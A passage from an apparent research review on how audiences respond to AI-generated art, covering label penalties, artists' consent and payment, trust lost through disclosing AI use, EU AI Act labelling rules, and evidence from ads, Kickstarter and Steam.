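| A machine prints a design that a person composed | Value depends on the person's work | Value falls if touch matters | Value mostly survives | Value mostly survives |
| The viewer thinks machines can be creative but not feel | Penalty stays | Penalty stays | Penalty stays | Penalty disappears |

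Existing evidence covers parts of this table. SuperPainter gives the effort explanation only partial support in the first case, because the human-labelled paintings still did better. *The Mind in the Object* supports the mind explanation over the touch explanation in the second. Millet's third experiment is the closest to the third case, though it didn't measure feelings.

No study seems to have varied effort, human connection and perceived mind separately and compared how much each changes the penalty for AI work. Carson and colleagues came close by measuring rival explanations together, but they studied makers rather than audiences. For audiences, effort seems to be one of several factors. Beliefs about human uniqueness seem to explain differences in how strongly people react better than they explain what people find missing in the work.

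### Is the penalty a bias?

Zhang and colleagues treat the penalty mainly as a bias, related to people's general reluctance to rely on algorithms. *Humans versus AI* compares AI labels with information about price and authenticity. People enjoy wine more when told, falsely, that it is expensive, and they prefer a painting presented as an original to an identical one presented as a forgery. The wine drinkers seem to have made a mistake, because the price didn't change the taste. It is less obvious that preferring the original is a mistake. People may care who painted it, as someone might care whether a letter really came from their grandmother.

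The philosophical paper *The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that even if contagion rests on magical thinking, it isn't clearly an irrational influence that distorts judgements about art. Newman is more cautious about such findings. According to Pacific Standard, he says they concern how people think about what makes originals valuable, not what actually does.

Whether the penalty is a mistake depends largely on what people are rating. In the first experiment by Zhang and colleagues, students rated paintings labelled as human-made as more delicate, meaning more refined, although people who saw no labels rated the two sets alike. Refinement is visible in the painting itself, so this looks like a bias. A lower rating for achievement is easier to defend, since painting a detailed forest by hand is harder than prompting an AI to generate one. Creativity falls in between, because the word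 can describe either a picture or the act of making it.

It can also be reasonable to judge a book by the effort that went into it when deciding whether to read it, but less so after reading it, when the reader has much better evidence of how good it is.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that marking down AI art could also be a rational way for people to protect the human role in art. That might justify buying human-made paintings or voting for rules that favour them, but not calling a picture less refined than it is. Researchers could separate mistakes from considered preferences by showing participants how much the label had changed their ratings and letting them revise. People who had misjudged the brushwork would probably correct their ratings, while people who cared about the painter might keep theirs.

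## How much do worries about artists' consent and jobs matter?

Someone can find an AI-made picture beautiful and still think it was wrong to make it. In early 2025, Christie's in New York sold a collection of AI-generated art for more than $700,000, beating its estimates. More than 6,000 artists protested because developers had trained the tools on copyrighted images without the artists' consent, according to Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*.

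Developers often don't pay the artists either, and the tools may compete with them. *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness* (AIhub, 2025), by a team that surveyed artists, calls the tools "inexpensive digital twins of their past selves".

The queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) used words such as "theft" and "invasion of privacy". One compared training to tracing, or directly copying another artist's work without permission or credit, which is taboo among fan artists. Another was upset that there was no way to opt out. But not all of the artists thought better consent would resolve their objections to the tools.

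### What people think after reading how the tools work

Ionela Bara, a researcher at ETH Zurich who studies how people perceive art, and colleagues tested whether moral objections grow when people learn how image generators work. *AI contextual information shapes moral and aesthetic judgments of AI-generated visual art* (2025) reports three experiments with 100 people each. In the first, participants saw 40 landscapes and portraits that DALL-E 3 had made in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half the participants saw only the pictures. The other half also read a short text explaining that the algorithm first learns from a large set of art images and descriptions, including artists' names, and then generates new images from prompts.

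People who read the text thought the pictures were less morally acceptable, especially when somebody stood to gain money or artistic acclaim from them.

The text did not mention consent, payment or jobs. Some readers may have worked out that the artists had not agreed, though many Americans don't know what developers do about permission. In a 2024 YouGov poll, 28% thought that AI companies rarely or never ask permission to use someone's material, and 22% that they always or usually do. But the text also makes producing a picture sound easy, and readers may have felt that someone who did so little work doesn't deserve the money or the acclaim. Either reaction would produce Bara's result. Sorolla died in 1923, so nobody could take commissions from him. Pictures in the style of a living illustrator might have provoked a stronger response.

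It is less clear whether the text also made the pictures less appealing. Bara writes in Scientific American that their aesthetic appeal did not change, and concludes that the text made people think about ethics, not aesthetics. But according to the paper's abstract, aesthetic appeal did fall in some contexts, and *Investigating the Role of AI-Generated Art in Shaping Moral and Aesthetic Judgments*, a conference summary by Bara, Ramsey and Cross, lists it among the ratings that fell. With 50 people per group, the sample was too small to rule out a modest drop. A simple comparison of averages would detect an effect of 0.24 (the size of the label effect in the 16 writing experiments) less than a quarter of the time.

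In the second experiment, the team told participants that some of the AI art had been exhibited in galleries, sold or praised by critics. Bara expected this to make the pictures more acceptable, because people often take success as a sign that something is good, but the information had no clear effect.

The third experiment tested for an automatic bias in people who had read nothing about the technology. Participants saw Impressionist paintings, some human-made and some AI-made, each with a category label such as "AI art" and a second label such as "good" or "bad". They had to press a button quickly if the picture and labels matched, and otherwise do nothing. Someone who automatically links human art with goodness should do better when the label for human art appears with "good". The team found no reliable sign of such a link.

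Bara concludes that people learn moral resistance to AI art over time, which goes beyond what the experiments show. The association task measured general feelings of good and bad, which could be neutral in someone with firm views about copyright. The first experiment measured an immediate reaction to one text, with no follow-up to see whether it lasted.

### Does knowing more make people more accepting?

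Bara's first experiment suggests that explaining creative AI tools can increase distrust, which would be surprising if people distrusted the tools because they didn't understand them. *Pilot Study on Student Public Opinion Regarding GAI* (2026) found almost no change in either direction. A small group of students answered the same questions before and after a lesson on generative AI. None changed their minds about whether it is okay to imitate a living artist's style, and one became more accepting of imitating a dead artist's.

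Using AI may affect people's views differently from reading about how developers train it. In February 2026, the pollster Freshwater Strategy asked British voters whether AI models should be allowed to learn from publicly available online content. Support exceeded opposition by 14 points among all voters and by 37 points among people who use AI assistants, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). Since 68% of voters said they used AI assistants, opposition must have exceeded support by about 35 points among the other 32%.

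Much of this gap could exist because people who object to AI avoid using it. But using AI may also make people more tolerant, since they benefit from the tools, while a lesson on training data mostly gives people a reason to object. People might respond better to a lesson that described a licensed model than they did to Bara's text.

### Would paying artists change people's minds?

Wang, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI and Artists*, tested payment directly with conjoint analysis, in which participants choose repeatedly between products that differ in several features, including price. Researchers use these choices to estimate how much each feature changes a product's appeal, then convert this into dollars by comparing it with the effect of price. In the first study, 200 people chose between T-shirts with AI-generated designs. Each extra dollar on the price lowered a shirt's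 appeal score by about 0.15, and adding the style of the Art Nouveau artist Alphonse Mucha raised it by 1.16, so his style was worth about $7.52.

In the second study, 168 people chose between pieces of AI-generated wall art priced from $14.99 to $49.99. The description of each piece included what the artist received:

| What participants read about the artist | Effect compared with no compensation |
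|---|---|
| A percentage of each sale | Clearly positive, and the largest |
| A flat fee for letting the AI learn the style | Positive, but indistinguishable from zero |
| The AI used no artist's style | Positive |

Participants would pay an average of $4.67 more for a picture in a named artist's style, but they also valued an assurance that the AI hadn't used anyone's style. Wang and colleagues suggest that people like what the styles add but don't want to feel guilty about it, and a royalty lets them enjoy a style without the guilt.

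The flat fee, the closest of the three to a licence for training data, was the only one without a clear benefit. Perhaps people think a single payment is a poor deal for an artist whose style can be sold for years. With only 168 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. Participants also spent no real money, and listing the artist's compensation beside the price probably made them think about it more than they would in a shop. Every picture on offer was AI-made, so the study can't show whether royalties would make AI art as attractive as human art.

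Another way to remove part of the consent problem is for artists to train an AI tool on their own past work. *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty* (2026) reports two studies of such tools with 774 people. Participants gave artists more credit for images made this way, but did not find the images more beautiful or become more willing to call them "true art". The extra credit may have little to do with consent, since the artist also contributed more to these images. The beauty result is more informative. If people disliked the look of AI art mainly because they thought developers had stolen the training data, they should have found these images at least somewhat more beautiful.

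Dolese argues that appropriation, job losses and copyright are central to the debate but don't account for all of the public's resistance. The Columbia team's early label effects also suggest this, since they predate the disputes over training data. Consent seems to matter more to whether people think a tool or a sale is acceptable than to how they rate a picture.

### What artists want in return

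*Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 459 people who identified as artists or worked in the arts. The researchers recruited about half through social media, flyers, artist groups and personal contacts, and the rest through a commercial panel, so the percentages are a rough guide to artists in general. Among respondents, 62% agreed that AI models threaten art workers, 45% agreed that the models are a positive development for art, and 22% agreed with both statements. Agreement was highest, at 80%, that developers should have to disclose in detail which works they train on.

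The survey also asked what compensation would be fair for using their art as training data:

| Terms | Share of artists |
|---|---|
| A share of profits | 25% |
| No payment, as long as for-profit companies don't profit | 23% |
| No payment, with no conditions | 22% |
| A flat fee | 12% |
| Not comfortable with any option | 9% |
| No payment, as long as nobody else profits | 6% |
| A tax, or something else | 3% |

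Lovato and colleagues emphasise that half of the artists did not need compensation. This could mislead developers, because more than half of those artists didn't want companies, or anyone else, to profit from their work. Artists who did want payment preferred a share of profits to a flat fee by about two to one, much as the shoppers preferred royalties.

Artists and the public also had similar views on who should own the results. When asked about an AI picture in their own style, 41% of artists said they should own it, 39% said the person who used the tool should, and 27% said the model's creators should. These were separate questions, so artists could agree with more than one. The 432 lay people in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024) also mostly favoured the user and the artists whose work had trained the model.

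Many creative workers have since started using AI regularly but still think that training it on artists' work should require consent. Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) divides creative workers into groups by attitude. The largest group, which Adobe calls the "Pragmatic Middle", makes up 41% of the total. Most of its members use AI at least weekly and 86% say it has been good for their work, but 92% believe that nobody should train AI on artists' work without consent. Both results suit Adobe commercially, because it sells AI tools and promotes its own image generator, Firefly, as an alternative to models trained on scraped art. The combination is still believable, since people can like a tool and disapprove of how its developer built it.

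### What the public says about permission and payment

Polls on consent show broad support for artists, but their results also tend to favour the sponsor's position. ARIA, the Australian record industry's trade body, commissioned a poll of 1,524 Australians in October 2026. Its *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech* reports that 78% would keep the rule that AI companies need permission to use Australian creative work, and 9% would change it. InPublishing reports that in a YouGov survey of 2,221 British adults for Cambridge University Press, 67% wanted companies to pay for the content they had used and 9% did not. Freshwater's British poll for a technology trade association found more support than opposition for letting AI learn from online content.

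The wording of the questions explains how both sponsors could get favourable results from British respondents. Freshwater asked about AI that can "learn" from sources such as blogs, forums and news articles, and didn't mention artists or payment. Someone could agree to that and still think the companies should pay. When YouGov asked Americans in 2024 whether AI models should be able to train on internet data, 44% said no and 20% said yes, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans.

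The ARIA poll deserves some credit for including an argument against its sponsor's position, that some AI companies might choose not to train their models in Australia. But respondents were choosing between keeping and changing a rule, with no questions about compromises. In *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026), Talbot Mills Research describes Australian focus groups that did discuss a compromise, a capped licence fee modelled on how radio stations pay for music. All six groups thought it was fair, and several people compared it to Spotify. Participants had no particular wish to weaken copyright to attract investment, but they cared more about artists getting paid than about preserving the current system.

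People also worry about many other effects of AI, often more than they worry about artists. In Talbot Mills' January 2026 survey of 2,010 Australians, 74% were concerned about AI replacing the work of musicians and artists and 72% about copyright in training, but these ranked eleventh and fourteenth out of 17 worries about AI. Even the lowest-ranked worry, inequality, concerned 66%. This fits the Pew survey in which few people named harm to art as their main reason for worrying about AI.

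### Lost work

In January 2026, 58% of respondents to a survey by the Association of Photographers, a British professional body, said they had already lost work to generative AI. About 600 of an estimated 3,000 members replied (PetaPixel, *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*, 2026). Photographers who had lost work had more reason to reply, and if none of the other members had lost any, the share among all members would be about 12%. The number of pictures visible on members' websites had also fallen by 46%, which the association attributed mainly to fear of scraping.

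Yet the same photographers reported that their income had risen 10% in a year. Some may have replaced the lost jobs with better-paid ones, and anyone who had given up photography would probably have left the association and not received the survey. Makridis, in *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, finds that creative work is already being reorganised, and suggests that hours and coordination may increase before pay adjusts. The larger losses are still forecasts. UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026) reports that UNESCO, the UN's culture agency, expects significant income losses for artists by 2028.

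People can act on this worry without waiting for the income figures. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the threat to illustrators' jobs made students favour the illustrators' paintings more strongly, although the students had read nothing about where the AI model's training data came from. They would presumably have reacted the same way to a generator trained only on licensed work.

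## What does disclosing AI use do to trust in the person who discloses it?

Jason Allen named Midjourney in his Colorado fair entry, and people still accused him of cheating. In most experiments on AI labels, the label describes the work of a stranger or a machine. A disclosure, meaning a maker's or platform's statement that AI was used, can also be an admission about how the maker works, which an audience can hold against an artist even if it likes the picture.

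Disclosing AI use reduced trust in all 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 people (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use. In the result closest to art, clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed using AI.

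People who often used AI themselves also lost trust in those who disclosed using it. Schilke and Reimann report in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that a positive view of technology reduced the effect slightly but didn't remove it.

### Why disclosure costs trust

Schilke and Reimann think disclosing AI use raises doubts about legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for their role. People expect a professor to read students' essays and a designer to do the designing. In their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann divide legitimacy into three parts: whether the behaviour seems typical, whether the person seems committed to the job, and whether the person seems authentic.

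In a preregistered experiment, 94 people imagined working at a warehouse and saw a letter from the managing director dismissing a coworker. One group learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the other saw a loading wheel and no mention of AI. Average trust in the director was 2.81 without the disclosure and 2.38 with it, a fall of 15% (standardised effect size 0.46, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.87).

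A dismissal letter is a harsh test, because people may resent a boss who didn't bother to write it himself. The loss of trust could be smaller for a designer who used AI on a logo. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 people judged a fictitious author before and after learning that AI had done the writing. They came to see the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable, especially when the writing was emotional or interpersonal. Much art is emotional too, so a songwriter might lose more trust than a copywriter, though neither study tested this.

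The director's disclosure also made him seem less typical, less committed and less authentic. Schilke and Reimann propose that people first notice that the behaviour is unusual, which makes them question the director's commitment and authenticity, and then trust him less. The ratings fit this order, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't establish it, because they randomly assigned only the disclosure.

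One result suggests that honesty earned the director some trust. When Schilke and Reimann analysed commitment alone, it accounted for a loss of 0.63 points of trust, but trust fell by only 0.43 points, so something in that model offset the other 0.20. Schilke told Ober that openness may bring a benefit that the penalty outweighs, and the offset could be that benefit. With a sample of 94 people, it could also be chance.

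The evidence that people raise these three concerns unprompted is weaker. Schilke and Reimann asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who said she used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants. About two in five (54 people) had no concerns. Only the other 76 answered further questions, which Schilke and Reimann used ChatGPT to score. Each question defined the kind of legitimacy it asked about. Many answers were about sincerity, probably in part because one definition mentioned actions that are "the right things to do and sincere".

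If the penalty starts with a feeling that AI use is unusual, it should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. Frequent AI users in the 13 experiments still penalised disclosure, but the more AI-literate of the 261 readers were more tolerant of AI authorship and sometimes appreciated it. Both results come from comparing different people at one time, so they can't show whether the penalty is fading.

### Telling people or getting caught

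Failing to disclose AI use damages trust more than disclosing it if someone finds out. Schilke told Ober that trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the AI use, for instance after running an AI detector. *How the Source of AI Disclosure Shapes Psychological Mechanisms and User Responses* (Choi and Zo, 2026) reports a similar preliminary result from 60 participants, who lost more trust and felt more betrayed when other people revealed the AI use than when the system disclosed it.

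Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront may be the better policy. For a maker who cares only about keeping trust, that depends on the chance of getting caught. Let D be the trust lost by disclosing, E the trust lost through exposure, and p the probability of exposure. Silence costs less on average when

p × E < D.

Suppose an illustrator would lose 20 points of trust by disclosing AI use and 30 by being exposed. Staying silent then loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. For a single picture, the chance is probably far lower, since most people are poor at recognising AI work. But the risk builds up over a career. If each of 20 pictures has a 5% chance of exposure, the probability of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Exposure over one picture may also make people doubt the other 19.

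These numbers are invented. The experiments may also overstate how much trust real artists lose by disclosing AI use. In the warehouse experiment, participants who saw no disclosure had little reason to think about AI. People who look at illustrations online often wonder about it, so an illustrator who says nothing may already have lost some trust to suspicion. Even artists who have never used AI can be suspected. Amazon reviewers, for example, accused writers of using it in books published before ChatGPT existed.

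### Do people want labels they wouldn't use themselves?

Audiences say they want makers to disclose AI use, as nearly all respondents did in the Russian KION Music poll, but they trust makers less for disclosing it. Schilke and Reimann call this a transparency dilemma in the title of their article, which EGADE Business School's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?* summarises.

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) showed readers political and lifestyle news with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and varied how much AI was involved. About two thirds of the readers preferred detailed disclosures, yet in the same experiment these lowered trust and willingness to subscribe, as LeeYouk (2026) reports in a review of the research in *Unspectacular Feed*. Detailed disclosures also led people to check sources more often. Most of the readers who preferred one line wanted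 the option to open a longer explanation. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* concludes that some disclosures avoid the dilemma between giving readers the detail they want and keeping their trust.

People can want AI use labeled and still trust the maker less when it is, without being inconsistent. Some want labels so that they can avoid AI work, and for them a label that lowers trust serves its purpose. The loss of trust is mainly a problem for makers, who risk it by disclosing, and for rules that rely on makers to be honest.

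Many people might want AI use labeled in other people's work but not in their own, though no sound survey seems to have asked the same people about both. A global survey of 13,000 people, which Schilke and Reimann cite, found that about half had used AI at work, but that figure doesn't show how many of them hid it.

Interviews show why someone might omit a label. LeeYouk spoke to a creator of finance content for an Instagram magazine who used AI to extend pictures to fit the page. The creator had never disclosed this because the edits seemed minor, and worried that viewers who saw an AI label would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. Another creator recalled a backlash against an animator who had used AI only to adjust colours. LeeYouk interviewed only two creators at this stage, so their accounts don't show how common this motive is.

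### Wording, reasons and credit

Explaining that AI did only a little, or that a human checked its work, does not seem to remove the trust penalty. Schilke and Reimann tested disclosures saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output. According to Ober, trust still fell, though possibly by less than without those explanations. In a preregistered experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a penalty for both AI-assisted messages and messages written entirely by AI. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that learning about AI use affected people more than any reassurance about why a newsroom used it or whether humans had checked the result.

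The stated reason for using AI makes some difference. In an online experiment with 1,171 people, *Perceived Legitimacy Matters* (Li and Lu, 2026) found that AI-generated news images lowered trust in news organisations compared with real photographs, whatever the disclosure. But people responded better when the organisation said it was protecting victims' privacy than when it said it was saving money or gave no reason. An illustrator who uses AI because it's cheaper may therefore do better to leave the reason out, although illustrations usually aren't expected to record events as news photographs are.

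Researchers distinguish labels that describe how a picture was made from labels that warn it may mislead. LeeYouk describes experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues in which both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. The plain AI labels had little effect on people's intentions to engage with a post, while warnings did more to discourage people from sharing misinformation. A warning suits a fake photograph of a flood, but on an honest AI-assisted painting it would wrongly imply deception. Viewers can also mistake a plain label for a warning, as LeeYouk's finance creator feared.

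LeeYouk's alternative is to turn disclosure into a form of credit. The system, called Unspectacular Feed, works in four steps:

1. A creator selects the AI techniques used in an image and can add the purpose, the AI model, a summary of the prompts and the original pictures.
2. The creator marks the altered regions.
3. An automatic detector compares the declaration with its own estimate of whether AI was involved.
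4. Viewers see this record, along with the creator's history of disclosures, and can blur the altered regions.

An illustrator who used AI for the clouds could show that the rest of the picture is her own work. Over time, a record of honest disclosures might also help her regain some of the trust she loses with each one.

LeeYouk tested the system with 15 creators and 15 viewers, using images related to the US-Iran conflict. Creators said the system helped them explain their decisions precisely. Viewers used the records and histories to judge trustworthiness and became more aware of partial AI edits. But viewers who approved of a disclosure did not consistently trust the image. Participants also questioned the detector's reliability.

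The sample is too small to show whether such a system reduces the trust penalty. The images were also about a war, where viewers mainly want to know whether something happened. Detailed records could also bother artists. One of the creators LeeYouk interviewed considered prompts private creative work, like sketches a painter might not want to publish.

### Effects on everything else people see

AI labels might also damage trust in things that have nothing to do with AI. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested this in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, using a probability sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. All participants read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated it.

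The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range, and made people less interested in learning about the policy. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation online. People saw only one small label at the end of one article, though, and seeing such labels every day might raise that general concern.

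About half the participants had first read a short text explaining that AI could write like a person and that news organisations increasingly used it. Wang and colleagues expected the text to strengthen the label's effect on perceived accuracy, but the text weakened it. Perhaps it made AI writing seem more normal, which would support Schilke and Reimann's view that the penalty depends on AI use seeming unusual. Or it might have narrowed the gap by making readers suspicious of the unlabelled article too, in which case human writers could also lose trust.

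Labelling some items can also make the others more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which only some items of disputed content carried warnings. People found the unlabelled items more credible, even after researchers explained the labelling policy. LeeYouk describes a similar result from Höltervennhoff and colleagues for AI labels. The labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, but they made participants more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images.

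The Columbia and Airbnb experiments found a similar boost for items without an AI label. This helps human artists only if the unlabelled work is made by humans. If only half the AI users in a gallery disclose their use, the others may get the extra credit intended for human artists, while those who disclose are penalised.

Mitrevska and colleagues argue for labelling human-made content too, so that people don't have to interpret a missing label. But anyone can claim to have made something by hand, and the claim is hard to check. Lim and colleagues found that viewers of short videos assume unlabelled work is human. Labelling human-made work may not help much while audiences still make that assumption, but it could become more valuable if they stop.

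### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act is one of the main laws that require AI labels. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, providers (the developers that supply AI systems) must make AI content detectable by machines, while deployers (the people and organisations that use those systems) must tell people about deepfakes and certain texts.

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
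| Providers of systems new to the market | Put machine-readable marks in AI-generated audio, images, video and text | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of systems already on the market by then | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| Deployers | Label deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployers | Label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

The December date comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, which gave existing systems four months beyond the original deadline so that developers could adapt without disrupting the market. The regulation also postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, but left the deployers' labelling duties at 2 August. The extension for existing systems ended on 2 December 2026, so all the duties in the table now apply.

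According to the law firm William Fry, the Commission's guidelines define a deepfake as content that noticeably resembles a person, object, place, entity or event that exists or plausibly could exist, and that could seem authentic or truthful to its likely audience. Fantastical pictures fall outside this definition, so a scene like *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* would probably not need a visible label. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, says an AI image in an advertisement counts as a deepfake if it misleads people about a product's appearance, but an image of a real product against an AI-generated background usually doesn't.

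Deployers must show a deepfake label when someone first encounters the content, and people must be able to see or hear it without special tools, according to Stephenson Harwood. The rules are lighter for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. Deployers can disclose deepfakes in these works in a way that doesn't interfere with presentation or enjoyment, according to an article on Mondaq, so a film might do it in the credits. But the Commission interprets this category of works strictly. The duty to label text covers only text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, so a novel or a love poem would normally fall outside it. Text under human review or editorial control is also exempt if someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

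The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet these duties. According to Ropes & Gray, regulators can fine a company that breaks the rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What the experiments suggest for such rules

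The rules are meant to reduce deception and manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). They aren't meant to give audiences a full account of how artists work. An unlabeled picture in an online gallery may still be AI-generated, because some AI-generated pictures are exempt. If viewers take a missing label as a sign of human work, the law could add to the undeserved credit that people who don't disclose their AI use already get.

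LeeYouk reports that Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed AI use were trusted less, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. They therefore argue that a mandate needs strong enforcement, because otherwise honest makers lose trust while others ignore the rule.

The machine-readable marks could help, because an artist who stays silent is more likely to be exposed if every AI image carries a hidden mark that platforms can read. But LeeYouk cites a recent audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 61% of test uploads with standard AI markers received a label. Platforms commonly removed the markers after upload, and a screenshot can also separate an image from its attached data. At a 61% chance of exposure, the illustrator in the invented example would still lose slightly less trust on average by staying silent (18.3 points) than by disclosing (20 points). The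 average loss from silence would be even smaller if an automatic label reduces trust less than exposure by another person does, as Choi and Zo's small study suggests.

Schilke and Reimann also suggest pairing compulsory disclosure with a campaign that presents AI use as normal. This idea has some support, since the label had a weaker effect on British readers who had first learned how common AI writing was. A company could reasonably run such a campaign for office emails. A government that ran one for art would be taking sides, because many artists dispute whether using AI should become normal.

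## Do people avoid AI-made work when they choose, listen and pay?

People give up nothing by answering a poll or rating a work, but acting on the same opinion can mean paying more or giving up a song they enjoy. Economists have long found that what people say they would pay differs from what they do pay, so the label effects and polls may be a poor guide to sales.

### Paying to finish a story

Abel and Johnson (2025) ran the most direct test in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*. They had 654 Americans read a short biography of the writer Jason Brown and then most of a short story that was supposedly typical of his work but was written by GPT-4. They told half the participants that ChatGPT was the author and let the other half assume it was Brown. In the story, a professor who can't finish his novel gets an email from a student who has used AI for ideas. The text broke off as the professor began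 to reply.

Participants then stated the most they would give up to read the ending, both in money from a 50-cent bonus and in minutes of dull transcription work (up to six). A computer picked either money or work and drew a random amount. Anyone who had offered at least that much gave up the amount drawn and read the ending. Because that amount didn't depend on the offer, participants had no reason to understate or exaggerate what the ending was worth to them.

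| Outcome | Story credited to Brown | Difference with AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Money offered | 18.0 cents | −0.2 cents |
| Work offered | 2.34 minutes | −0.04 minutes |
| Time spent on the first part | 162 seconds | −4 seconds |
| Overall rating of the story | | −0.28 standard deviations |

Only the fall in ratings was statistically significant, and it was close to the effect in the 16 writing experiments by Raj and colleagues. Even the 37% of participants who said they would pay more for human writing offered about the same money and work under either label, although they rated AI-labeled writing half a standard deviation lower.

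The study is too small to show that the label had no effect on money. Across all participants, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher. A fall of 0.28 standard deviations should therefore lower offers by about

0.28 × 4.8 = 1.3 cents.

The margin of error was about 2.5 cents either way, so the study could easily have missed a drop of that size, but it does rule out a fall of more than about 15%. By contrast, in the Columbia team's sixth experiment, where nobody had to pay, an AI label cut the suggested price of a painting by 62%.

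Abel and Johnson also point out that participants made their offers halfway through the story, when they already wanted to know what the professor would do and could judge the writing for themselves. Someone who dislikes AI fiction might never have started reading. The decisions were also private, and some people may buy human-made work partly so that others can see them do it.

### Clicking on advertisements

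NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes research by Anindya Ghose and colleagues that compared ads by human experts with ads that AI had modified or made from scratch. The fully AI-made ads got up to 19% more clicks than the human ones, but disclosing the use of AI cut clicks by 31.5%. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* attributes the latter figure to the field test. In the abstract, reproduced in Compass Lexecon's *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), the figure is "up to 31.5%", so the typical loss may be smaller. If both maximum figures applied to the same ad, an AI version would get 119 clicks without a label and about 82 with one, for every 100 clicks on the human version.

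People can also react when they only suspect that AI was used. In *AI in disguise*, Exner, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) studied ads that Taboola placed on news sites after it gave advertisers a free image generator in 2023. The ads did not disclose AI use. The team compared 1,186 sets of ads, containing 4,633 ads in total. In each set, the same advertiser had created both AI-made and human-made versions on the same day, for the same product and campaign. Within these sets, AI-made and human-made images did about equally well.

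The team then asked five online raters per image whether it looked AI-made. These are the average click rates:

| Image | Didn't clearly look AI-made | Looked AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human-made | 0.67% | 0.55% |

Exner and colleagues adjusted for the campaign and the image's visual features. They estimated that AI generation raised the odds of a click by about a third when an image looked definitely human-made (e^0.287 = 1.33) and lowered them by about a fifth when it looked definitely AI-made (e^(0.287 − 0.518) = 0.79).

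How artificial an image looked was not randomly assigned, so the features that made raters suspicious may have put people off for other reasons. Garbled lettering, for example, looks careless whoever produced it. The AI images also came from Stable Diffusion 2, an old model, and fewer of today's AI images may look AI-made.

The gap was larger in a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* reports a click rate of 0.98% for the AI-made ads and 0.65% for a professional designer's. But the AI system was built to predict which ads would perform well, and it was compared with only one designer. People who click on an ad for a hiking trip are also showing interest in the trip, and may not care who made the picture.

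### Backing a project

Kickstarter backers pay for things that don't exist yet, so they have to judge the maker. On 29 August 2023, the site began requiring creators to disclose their use of AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, studied 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or the year after the rule. They subtracted the change in funding for other projects from the change for AI-related ones, to remove the effect of anything that affected the whole site. The two groups of projects had followed similar trends before the rule. By this measure, the rule cut the money raised by AI-related projects by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%.

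These are large effects on real spending, but they may not be due entirely to disclosure. Wang and Liang counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained a keyword such as "neural network" or "ChatGPT", so the group includes gadgets and software as well as comics and games. About 15% of projects matched. If that share was the same in both years, roughly 3,000 AI-related projects ended after the rule began, but only 1,220 projects disclosed using AI, so most of the group carried no disclosure. Backers may have been tiring of AI projects for other reasons.

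Among projects that ended after the rule and disclosed AI use, those where AI produced most of the output raised less than those where it played a supporting part. This matches the polls on AI that assists or replaces artists. Projects with specific, personal explanations tended to raise more money, and those with gushing explanations tended to raise less.

### Buying games

The games store Steam has required developers to disclose generative AI since January 2024. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reports an analysis of 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, of which 17.9% disclosed AI use. Those that did had about 53% fewer reviews than games with similar publishers, genres and developer experience. Review counts are a rough stand-in for the number of players.

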